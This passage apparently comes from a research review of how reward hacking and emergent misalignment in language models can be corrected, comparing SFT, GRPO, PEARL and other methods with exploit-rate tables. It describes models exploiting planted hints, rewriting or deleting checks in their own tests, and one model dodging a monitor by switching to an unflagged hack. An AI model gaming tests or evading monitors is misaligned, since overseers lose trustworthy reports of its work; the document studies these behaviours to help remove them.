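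| SFT | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% | – |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

PEARL also had the highest accuracy, with and without hints. Prefix-SFT included the same half-finished cheats in training, but its correction lasted no longer than plain SFT's, so seeing them isn't enough. The model seems to need practice recovering from them in its own words.

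The comparison with GRPO is uneven because PEARL sampled up to 12 answers per prompt in this experiment, while GRPO sampled four. He et al. matched the number of samples only in the insecure-code experiments. They also retrained at three learning rates, and the ranking of the methods mostly held, except that at the highest rate all of them lost most of their effect on hints after 2,000 examples.

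On the smaller Qwen3-4B, SFT's correction lasted better than PEARL's. Both models had an exploit rate of about 7.5% after further training on 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000 the SFT model's rate was much lower. The researchers attribute this to SFT's training data, which targets the cue directly. That can't be the whole explanation, because SFT used the same kind of data on GPT-OSS-20B and lasted no better than GRPO. Unrelated training raised the Qwen models' exploit rates only slightly, from 3.9% to 4.5% for SFT and from 1.6% to 4.0% for PEARL.

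A correction could be superficial if the model still reasons toward the planted answer and changes only the final letter. He and colleagues checked for this by having a judge read the reasoning, without the final answer, on 30 questions with hints. In the cheating model, 33% of the correct final answers followed reasoning that was heading for the planted option. After each correction they evaluated, this was at most 7%.

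### Insecure code and an untouched model

The researchers trained the second model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, the data that produces emergent misalignment. Afterwards, 29.5% of its answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned, meaning GPT-4o-mini scored them below 30 out of 100. No cue triggers this behavior, so the researchers could not write examples that target it. They corrected the model with 500 general safety questions and safe answers written by a model. They also tried two published remedies, training the model on secure code and training it to recognize its own writing.

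He and colleagues also trained the untouched GPT-OSS-20B on the insecure code for as long as the corrected models, a comparison missing from the hint results. The table shows the share of misaligned answers. In this experiment, GRPO and PEARL both start from a one-epoch SFT warmup.

| Model | Before retraining | 2,000 insecure examples | 6,000 | 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 26.5% |
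| Corrected by self-recognition | 5.2% | 14.1% | 19.9% | 25.7% |
| Corrected by SFT on secure code | 4.6% | 11.3% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| Corrected by SFT on safety data | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
| Corrected by GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Corrected by PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

The paper calls SFT's suppression fragile because misalignment returned to 14.8%. But in the first row, a model that had never seen insecure code became misaligned faster than the one that had learned the behavior and then lost it. So the return after SFT is not evidence that the original mechanism survived.

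The slow return also does not show that SFT erased the behavior. If a correction only erased the behavior, the model should relearn it about as fast as the untouched model does. Most of these models relearned it more slowly, so the correction must have added some resistance. The 500 safe answers may have taught a habit that takes a while to undo by training on insecure code, whether or not the old pathway is still intact. Training an untouched model on the same 500 answers and then on insecure code would show how much resistance the answers provide by themselves, but the study does not include this control.

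The self-recognition row is the closest to a correction without safety content, and its results closely match the untouched model's, as we would expect if the correction had erased the behavior. But before retraining, this model's average alignment score was 63, compared with 83 for the untouched model and 66 for the misaligned one, so it had hardly been corrected.

PEARL's advantage held on 48 other questions, where its misalignment rose from 1.6% to 2.0% over 18,000 examples while SFT's rose from 4.7% to 10.4%. It also held with three other judges, which matters because GPT-4o-mini had supplied the reward. But much of the resistance seems to come from reinforcement learning rather than from the stored cheats. Without the SFT warmup, GRPO with 24 answers per prompt ended at 1.5% after 18,000 examples and PEARL with the same number ended at 0.12%, both far below the untouched model's 26.5%.

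Training on unrelated reasoning data did not bring this misalignment back after any of the corrections the researchers tested this way. In the model corrected with SFT, misalignment fell further with this training, from 3.6% to 0.9%.

### Why benign training revived one exploit and not another

In *A Study of Post-Training for Removing Hidden Objectives* (2026), discussed in the overwriting section, benign training did not revive planted exploits after an SFT cleanup. In the hint experiment, however, it nearly doubled GPT-OSS-20B's exploit rate. The two setups differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

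| | Hint experiment | Hidden-objectives report |
|---|---|---|
| Task | MMLU-Pro questions with 4 to 10 options, answered with worked reasoning | MMLU questions with a planted cue |
| What counts as an exploit | A question the model gets right without the hint and switches to the planted answer with it | Apparently any question on which it gives the planted answer |
| Rate in untouched GPT-OSS-20B | 26.1% | 88.5% to 98.0%, depending on the cue |
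| Benign data | 6,000 math and programming solutions | Up to 500 multiple-choice questions, from MMLU or a science exam |
| Change after SFT correction | 5.9% to 11.1% (GPT-OSS-20B), 3.9% to 4.5% (Qwen3-4B) | 47.3% to 32.7%, averaged over Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B |

The choice of measure matters because a model can give the planted answer by chance. If a model ignores the cue, gets 60% of four-option questions right and spreads its errors evenly, it still gives the planted answer about 13% of the time. The flip-based measure excludes nearly all of these cases, but the second measure includes them, which makes a real change of five points harder to detect, especially when the averaged rates have a standard deviation of 27 points.

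The benign data probably matters more. The benign stage trained the model to answer multiple-choice questions correctly, which is close to what the cleanup did, so it may have worked as a second cleanup. The report's five cleanup methods left average exploit rates between 47% and 89%, but after benign SFT all five groups ended between 33% and 36%, compared with 28% to 30% for a clean model after ordinary SFT. The final rate therefore depended much more on the benign data than on how well the first correction had worked.

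The hint experiment had a similar result. Qwen3-4B's exploit rate was 74.8% after GRPO alone and fell to 5.2% after SFT on the 6,000 reasoning examples, so unrelated SFT can remove an exploit as well as revive one.

The studies also agree on the smaller models, since the rise of 0.6 points in Qwen3-4B after SFT was within the variation between runs. The clear revival in the hidden-objectives report was in GPT-OSS-20B, where DPO had cut the metadata exploit to 31.0% and further DPO on benign data raised it to 90.5%. The untouched model's rate was 88.5%, so the model may have regained its original tendency to trust the metadata rather than the planted habit. The report gives no figures for benign training after a successful SFT cleanup of GPT-OSS-20B.

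### Drift toward an earlier state

To explain why training on harmless data can undo a correction, Poppi and Lukas (2026) propose in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Safety Reversion Under Fine-Tuning* that part of the change follows a direction set by the model's training history. They studied refusal of harmful requests, where the earlier state is a model that follows instructions but hasn't yet learned to refuse.

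No such model was available, so they built stand-ins by fine-tuning the pretrained model on ordinary chat data without safety training. They ran 128 harmful prompts through a stand-in and through the released, safety-trained model, and averaged the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, in a late layer. The reversion direction is the first average minus the second:

v = μ(helpful-only) − μ(safety-trained)

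For Llama-3.1-8B, one study built nine stand-ins from three datasets, and the resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.863. The study then fine-tuned the safety-trained model on general instructions, school mathematics or JSON formatting, and measured how much of the movement in its activations followed this direction, v. The score is the net movement along v divided by the total length of the path between saved checkpoints. For example, if v points along the first axis and the activations move by (1, 2) and then by (1, −2), the net movement along v is 2, the path length is about 4.5 and the score is about 0.45.

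Poppi and Lukas fixed their test after four pilot runs and then trained five more. In all five, movement along the reversion direction v exceeded the level expected from random variation between prompts. Across the five runs together, it accounted for 29.5% of the path, compared with 6.8% at the 95th percentile of the random comparison. In four runs on instructions and mathematics, the average share of unsafe answers rose from about 3% after one update to about 20% after 100. This share correlated with alignment to the reversion direction (rank correlation 0.958), but both tend to rise during training, and Poppi and Lukas present the correlation as descriptive.

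Adding a penalty during fine-tuning for moving along v cut the share of Llama's answers that were unsafe after 100 updates from 24.6% to 5.7%, while rewarding the movement raised it to 48.8%. In all six models tested, from 3 to 14 billion parameters, the penalty produced the fewest unsafe answers and the reward produced the most.

The control with random directions weakens the causal claim. Blocking movement along a random direction also made the model safer in four of five cases. The average improvement over all five was 9.3 points, compared with 9.0 for the reversion direction in the same set of runs, so restraining the model's movement in almost any direction may preserve some safety. Poppi and Lukas reply that fine-tuning follows their direction by itself, and that they could predict the effect of blocking it. Other factors also seem to matter, because mixing rehearsed refusals into the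 fine-tuning cut Llama's unsafe answers from 20.7% to 0.4% but reduced the movement along v by only about 31%.

The researchers say that the stand-ins are not the model's real ancestors, that the evidence concerns the neighborhood of each safety-trained model, and that most of the movement in fine-tuning is not along v. Their random comparison also can't rule out that models move toward the stand-ins because the training data is similar. They built the stand-ins by training on ordinary chat, then found that training on ordinary instructions moves a model toward them. The runs on mathematics and JSON make it less likely that similar data is the full explanation.

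The link to shallow alignment is closer. Poppi and Lukas computed how a small step along v changes the next token after a harmful prompt, and found that it favors openings that engage with the request over refusals. The model drifts back, at least at first, by becoming less likely to open with a refusal.

It is not obvious which earlier state the coding model would return to. It wrote honest code, then learned to special-case tests through reinforcement learning, and was corrected last. Poppi and Lukas attribute the pull toward an earlier state to the breadth of pretraining, so on their account benign training should move the model toward its state before the hack. The GPT-OSS-20B hint results fit, since the rate rose from 5.9% to 11.1%, toward the untouched model's 26.1%. The Qwen3-4B results don't, because unrelated training lowered the failed GRPO model's rate from 74.8% to 5.2%, well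 below the untouched model's 19.8%.

### Which studies include a clean model

How quickly a behavior returns is weak evidence of whether it was erased unless a clean model gets the same retraining. The counting and distillation experiments included this control. The studies in this section compare as follows.

| Study | Retraining data | Clean comparison |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, hints | Original cheating examples, unrelated reasoning | No figures for a clean model |
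| He and colleagues, insecure code | Original insecure code, unrelated reasoning | Untouched model, for the insecure code only |
| Hidden-objectives report | Benign questions only | Clean model after ordinary SFT |
| Qi and colleagues | 100 harmful answers | None |
| Poppi and Lukas | Benign tasks only | Random directions, but no model that lacked the earlier behavior |

The missing control matters most for the hints, the behavior here closest to reward hacking. An earlier preprint of the study, *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models* by He, Jiang and colleagues, lists a curve labeled "Base" in the figure for this retraining, but its discussion of the figure gives no values for that curve.

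Even with those values, the comparison would need care, because the untouched GPT-OSS-20B starts with a cheating rate of 26.1% and the corrected model starts at 5.9%. A fairer control would be an untouched model trained on the same 1,000 honest examples, which should lower its rate too, and then on the same 2,000 cheating examples. If this control also reached about 35%, the 70.3% habit would have left no detectable trace in the corrected model. If it stayed near 10%, the corrected model would have kept something that helped it relearn to cheat.

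## What the findings imply for correcting reward hacking

The corrections that researchers have examined most closely acted on behaviors learned in pretraining, such as GPT2-medium's toxic language and the counting models' ability to count a's. A coding model learns to special-case tests later, during reinforcement learning, when it already has programming skills. Studies of heavily practiced behaviors give little indication of how easily training can remove one learned so recently.

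### Two predictions for a late-learned hack

In the toy model from the first section, pretraining would supply the first number in the residual stream, which signals a chance to special-case. Reinforcement learning would add the neuron that turns this signal into a push of 6.

If the hack is a small addition that training on honest examples can remove, correction sets the neuron's value vector back to zero. The model still recognizes the opportunity and can still explain the exploit, but this knowledge no longer affects the code it writes. Further training should teach it to hack no faster than it would teach a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before the reinforcement learning.

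The correction could itself be a thin addition, in which a later layer learns to subtract 6 and the neuron stays as it was. The hack could then return without any further training on hacking. If unrelated training wears away a third of the correction but leaves the neuron unchanged, the push is 6 − 4 = 2, above the threshold of 1, and the model special-cases again. If the training wears away a third of both, the push is 4 − 4 = 0 and the model does not special-case. The prediction therefore requires the correction to fade faster than the hack. That is plausible when the correction was brief and the hack earned reward over a long run, but none of these studies measured whether it happens.

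The knowledge survives in both cases, and it may be enough for hacking to return if the tests stay weak. When Hu and colleagues gave four models this knowledge through synthetic documents, all four began to hack once reinforcement learning rewarded hacking. Even a model that has lost its hack can learn it again if it is trained on the same tests.

### How a model stores a hack

The models in *From Rebound to Remedy* (April 2026) learned to rewrite their own tests. Reinforcement learning hardly moved their concept directions, so whatever the training added must be elsewhere in the model.

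In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar used GRPO to train Gemma 3 1B to exploit answer hints silently. The resulting model got 98% of multiple-choice questions right with a hint and 38% without one, and its written reasoning never mentioned the hint. To find what had changed inside the model, they used cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder is a network that learns to predict the output of a model's MLP blocks from their input, using only a few active features at a time. In the cross-layer kind, a feature found at one layer can also contribute to the output of later layers. Singhal and Kumar used transcoders trained on the original Gemma and did not retrain them, so where the transcoders predicted the fine-tuned model badly, GRPO had presumably added new computation.

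The errors were concentrated in layers 20 to 23 of 26, late in the network, like most of the wrappers in the counting models. Two features were active on every prompt tested after GRPO, but on none of them in the original model. Both belong to a dictionary learned from the original Gemma, so they were presumably active in that model on other text. If so, GRPO put existing features to a new use.

The evidence that these changes carry out the cheating is weak. The pattern of errors was almost the same for correct and wrong hints (a correlation of 0.971), which Singhal and Kumar take as proof of a hiding mechanism that ignores the hint's content. But they also report that the hint-specific part of the signal was about a tenth the size of the total change from GRPO, and that the transcoders could not separate hint-reading from harmless changes in format. A shared format change ten times larger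 than the hint-specific signal would by itself produce a correlation close to 1. Transcoders can also misrepresent how a model computes its output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model with a known structure in which transcoders replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same results.

If these figures are representative, a developer who edited the layers that changed most would mostly be editing things unrelated to cheating.

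Another way to measure how thin a hack is would be to find the smallest addition to the model that can teach it. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, made Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct broadly misaligned by training a rank-1 LoRA adapter in a single layer, about the smallest addition possible, on bad medical advice. The same method hardly worked for reward hacking. It raised the model's hacking score by 17.1 points on a 100-point scale, while rank-32 adapters in every layer raised it by 44.1. The larger adapters also trained at five times the learning rate, so size may not be the whole reason for the gap. Still, the results suggest that this hack takes a larger adapter to learn than the misalignment did.

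In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer can remove a hack from a model. They added two sets of neurons to every layer of Qwen3-8B, froze the original weights, and trained the model with GRPO on the Countdown-Code puzzles, where a model can earn full reward by tampering with its own test. A monitor flagged one kind of hack, replacing the test with one that passes automatically. Flagged answers updated only the second set of neurons, while unflagged answers updated both. The researchers also trained the first set alone on programming problems with no way to cheat.

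With both sets active, the model used the flagged hack in up to 38% of its answers. After the researchers deleted the second set, hacking of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. In a control run where every answer updated both sets, deleting the second set left a hacking rate of about 22%. Ordinary GRPO had spread the hack over whatever parameters it could change, so a developer who discovers a hack after training shouldn't expect to find it in one removable place.

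### Safety training that stopped at chat

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes the closest thing to a correction of reward hacking in a real training pipeline. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied models that had become broadly misaligned because they learned to hack in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning. They then gave the models safety training on chat-like prompts with RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which rewards answers that people prefer.

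According to *Conditional misalignment*, this training reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like evaluations. On agentic evaluations, where the model works through a task by itself, up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained, depending on the evaluation. That figure measures misalignment in general, not how often the models still cheated on tests.

The pattern fits a correction that depends on context, as when the counting models lost an old skill under only one task marker. A wrapper or a bypass that acts only on chat-like prompts would produce this pattern. So would erasure, if separate neurons drive misbehavior in chats and in agentic tasks and the training affected only the chat neurons. *Conditional misalignment* describes only behavioral results from Anthropic's study, and these can't show which of the three mechanisms is responsible.

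Chat training sometimes carries over to other contexts. After such training, the GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code gave very few misaligned answers, even under a system prompt related to coding. But that prompt only changed the format of open-ended questions. It did not involve a long task with tools, which is where Anthropic's correction failed.

Mixing insecure code and chat data in a single training run worked much worse than training on them in sequence. After training on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% chat, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned under the coding prompt. Adding honest chat examples to a run that also rewards hacking may therefore hide the side effects without preventing them.

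### Repairing a misaligned model

Epifano compared three kinds of data for repairing a misaligned model. The model had trained on equal parts bad medical advice and ordinary chat, and 28.5% of its coherent answers to 56 open-ended questions were misaligned. For each kind, he continued training the same adapter for 107 steps on 1,712 examples.

| Further training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
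| Ordinary chat | 14.9% |
| Correct answers to the original medical questions | 2.4% |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% |

The untouched Qwen model gave misaligned answers 0.6% of the time. The corrections beat ordinary chat by 12.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.8 to 19.2. The interval is wide because each condition had only three training runs. Correct answers to new medical questions worked as well as corrected answers to the original questions, which suggests that the data had to come from the right domain but did not have to use the same prompts. Both repaired models still gave worse medical advice than the untouched one, by 10.5 and 12.8 points out of 100.

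The rank-1 adapter changes one weight matrix by the product of one column and one row. Adding a second change on top would generally require a second column and row, which the adapter doesn't have, so the correction had to alter the original change rather than leave it in place and cover it. This makes the experiment a favorable case for the first prediction. Correcting a whole network, with billions of trainable weights, has no such constraint. Even in the adapter's case, Epifano did not test whether the repair survives further training, and he leaves open whether it removed the tendency or suppressed it.

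### Replacing cheating examples before training

Epifano's test on reward hacking changed the data before the model learned to hack, so it measures how well edited data prevents a hack and provides no evidence about removing one. He used 605 examples from *School of Reward Hacks*, a dataset by Taylor and colleagues that pairs gamed answers with honest ones, and mixed them with an equal number of harmless examples. He left out 100 coding tasks that had no honest counterpart. He then either deleted a quarter of the cheating examples (151) or replaced them with honest answers. A model judged the results on 150 new tasks that offered a way to cheat.

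| Training data | Answers judged to be hacks |
|---|---|
| None (untouched model) | 12% |
| All cheating examples kept | 71% |
| A quarter deleted | 71% |
| A quarter replaced with honest answers to the same prompts | 39% |
| A quarter replaced with honest answers to other prompts | 36% |

Replacement beat deletion by 21.0 points on the 100-point hacking score (confidence interval 7.9 to 34.0, p = 0.020). This would count as a clear effect under the rule Epifano applied to his other comparisons, but his plan for this experiment also required a difference of at least 21.3 points, half of what the cheating examples had added. He therefore calls the result unresolved. Honest answers to other prompts of the same kind again did about as well.

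Deletion probably failed because every remaining prompt that offered a way to cheat still came with a cheating answer. After replacement, a quarter of those prompts came with an honest one. For the coding model, removing cheating solutions from the next dataset may accomplish little unless honest solutions to similar tasks replace them.

Unlike the models in Anthropic's study, this model never became broadly misaligned. Between 0.8% and 1.4% of its answers to the open-ended questions were misaligned in every condition. Correcting a hack can therefore be a separate job from correcting its side effects, and success at one is poor evidence of success at the other.

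### Correcting the prompts where the hack occurred

The evidence favors correcting a model on the kind of prompt that made it misbehave. Supervised fine-tuning worked in the hidden-objectives report when the cleanup data contained the planted cues, whereas Anthropic's chat-style training left much of the agentic misalignment in place. For the coding model, the right data would be honest solutions to programming tasks with weak tests, in the same format as the reinforcement learning, including long tasks with tools if the training included them. The developers can find such prompts more easily than outsiders because they have the training logs.

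Developers may not have a complete list of the hacks. When Ward and colleagues subtracted reward from the answers their monitor flagged, Qwen3-8B completely stopped replacing its tests. Instead, it learned to delete a check from them. It did this in about 26% of its answers, and the monitor never flagged it. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the model was honest. Correction data built from the answers a monitor flags would miss the same kind of hack, so developers should also score a sample of solutions with hidden tests that the model can't edit.

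*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to target the correction more precisely. The method reconstructs a reward function that would explain how RLHF changed a model's answers, splits it into features with a sparse autoencoder, and retrains the model without the features that known hacks score highly on. The paper reports more than 90% precision in identifying hacks, but it tested wordiness, needless refusals and a synthetic case, not cheating on tests. The features also come from the reconstructed reward, so they do not show where the model itself stores the hack.

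### Practicing recovery

In He and colleagues' hint experiment, training GPT-OSS-20B from partly hacked answers made the correction last longer. The coding equivalent would be to store special-cased solutions, cut them off at random points, let the model continue, and reward only the continuations that pass hidden tests. In a task with tools, recovery might also mean undoing an edit to the test file, which none of these studies tried.

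The correction's durability depends on the method's settings. With four continuations from each starting point, adding a second half-finished cheat per prompt made the correction less durable, because He and colleagues compare continuations only within the same starting point and four are too few for a reliable comparison. With eight continuations, adding the second cheat gave the most durable results, but this required 24 sampled answers per prompt, compared with four for their standard GRPO.

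Larger groups may account for some of PEARL's benefit. GRPO with eight answers per prompt and no stored cheats ended at "over 20%" after 2,000 cheating examples, a figure too imprecise to compare closely with the 21.8% that PEARL reached with its default settings. On Qwen3-4B, plain supervised fine-tuning also outlasted PEARL. Recovery training is worth trying, but the evidence for it on narrow hacks comes mainly from one model.

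### Checking the training signal

GRPO needs groups that contain both honest and cheating answers, and developers can check before training how often they will get one. If the model answers honestly with probability p, the share of groups of n answers that contain both kinds is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model is honest in one of every ten attempts, 57% of groups of eight will contain both honest and hacking attempts. If it is honest in one of every thousand, only 0.8% of groups will be mixed, and training will make little progress.

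A short round of supervised fine-tuning can create the missing contrast. In He and colleagues' experiments, it made GRPO work on Qwen3-4B, but the model's accuracy without hints was then only 40.8%, compared with 47.4% after supervised fine-tuning alone and 53.8% before the model was trained to cheat.

When the samples do vary, reinforcement learning can repair faults caused by fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) describes models that lost accuracy after training on flawed worked solutions to school math problems. GRPO on the original problems brought their accuracy back close to that of models trained on correct solutions, even when every solution had been flawed. The models presumably still got some answers right, which would have given GRPO both right and wrong answers to compare. The evidence for "unlearning" is recovered accuracy, which can't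 show whether the flawed reasoning is gone.

Supervised fine-tuning also needs data that gives the model something to correct. In Epifano's repair experiment, the loss on ordinary chat started at 0.63 and fell only to 0.57, while the loss on corrected medical answers started at 1.49 and fell to 1.18. He infers that the misaligned model already predicted ordinary chat well, so those examples had little to correct. A high initial loss on the correction data is an easily measured sign that the data addresses something the model gets wrong.

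The exploit rate can also be misleading when accuracy isn't also measured. He and colleagues tried unlearning by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the cheating examples. On Qwen3-4B, this produced the lowest exploit rate of any method, 0.6%, but the model answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly.

### Testing where the model will work

A corrected coding model needs testing on agentic coding tasks, where misalignment persisted in Anthropic's models. The prompts should resemble the environment in which the model learned to hack. *Conditional misalignment* points out that someone who doesn't know the original training data is unlikely to guess which cues matter, but the developers can reuse the system prompts, file layouts and test formats from their own reinforcement learning.

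Developers should also train the corrected model further, on the kind of data it is likely to be trained on next, and then test it again. That might be ordinary reasoning examples or programming tasks for a released model, or another round of reinforcement learning for the company's own next version. In the second case, fixing the tests that determine the reward may matter more than any change to the model. The best baseline is the checkpoint saved before the hack appeared, given the same honest examples and the same further training.

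### Costs, and when a bypass is enough

A simpler remedy would be to return to that saved checkpoint and train again with better tests. This removes the hack, but it also discards whatever else the reinforcement learning taught. In Ward and colleagues' setup, all the learning went into two sets of added neurons, so deleting both would restore the starting model exactly. That model already hacked 4.7% of the time, and the 16-point gain in solved puzzles would be lost. Routing the hack into removable neurons avoids this loss, but only if the developers set it up in advance, with a monitor and a second set of tasks that offer no chance to cheat.

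Another preventive method, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that hacking is allowed, so that it doesn't associate hacking with being malicious. *Conditional misalignment* reports that this cut broad misalignment in Anthropic's setting by 75% to 90%, and that the company has begun using the method to train Claude. Inoculation prompting targets the side effects of hacking and doesn't remove the hacking itself. In smaller experiments with supervised fine-tuning, prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt brought the misalignment back.

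A developer might object that this effort is unnecessary if a company hosts a model, never publishes its weights and doesn't train it further, because a hack that nothing triggers does no harm. The objection is reasonable under those conditions, since erasure has drawbacks and a broad set of behavioral tests measures what the company's customers will experience.

But a bypass can fail without any retraining. In the toy model, the bypass lowers the cheating neuron's input by 1.8. If a prompt's signal is 2.2 instead of 2, the remaining input of 0.4 produces a push of 1.2, and the model cheats. In the erased model, the push stays at 0 however strong the signal is. Whether this matters depends on how well testing covers the situations that most strongly trigger cheating, such as a long task with an easily edited test file and no honest solution that the model can find.

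Companies also rarely leave a model unchanged for long, and a bypass that works well enough in one version may not last through the training of the next. When the weights are published, the developer controls neither the prompts nor the later training. In the hint experiment, even unrelated training weakened GPT-OSS-20B's correction.
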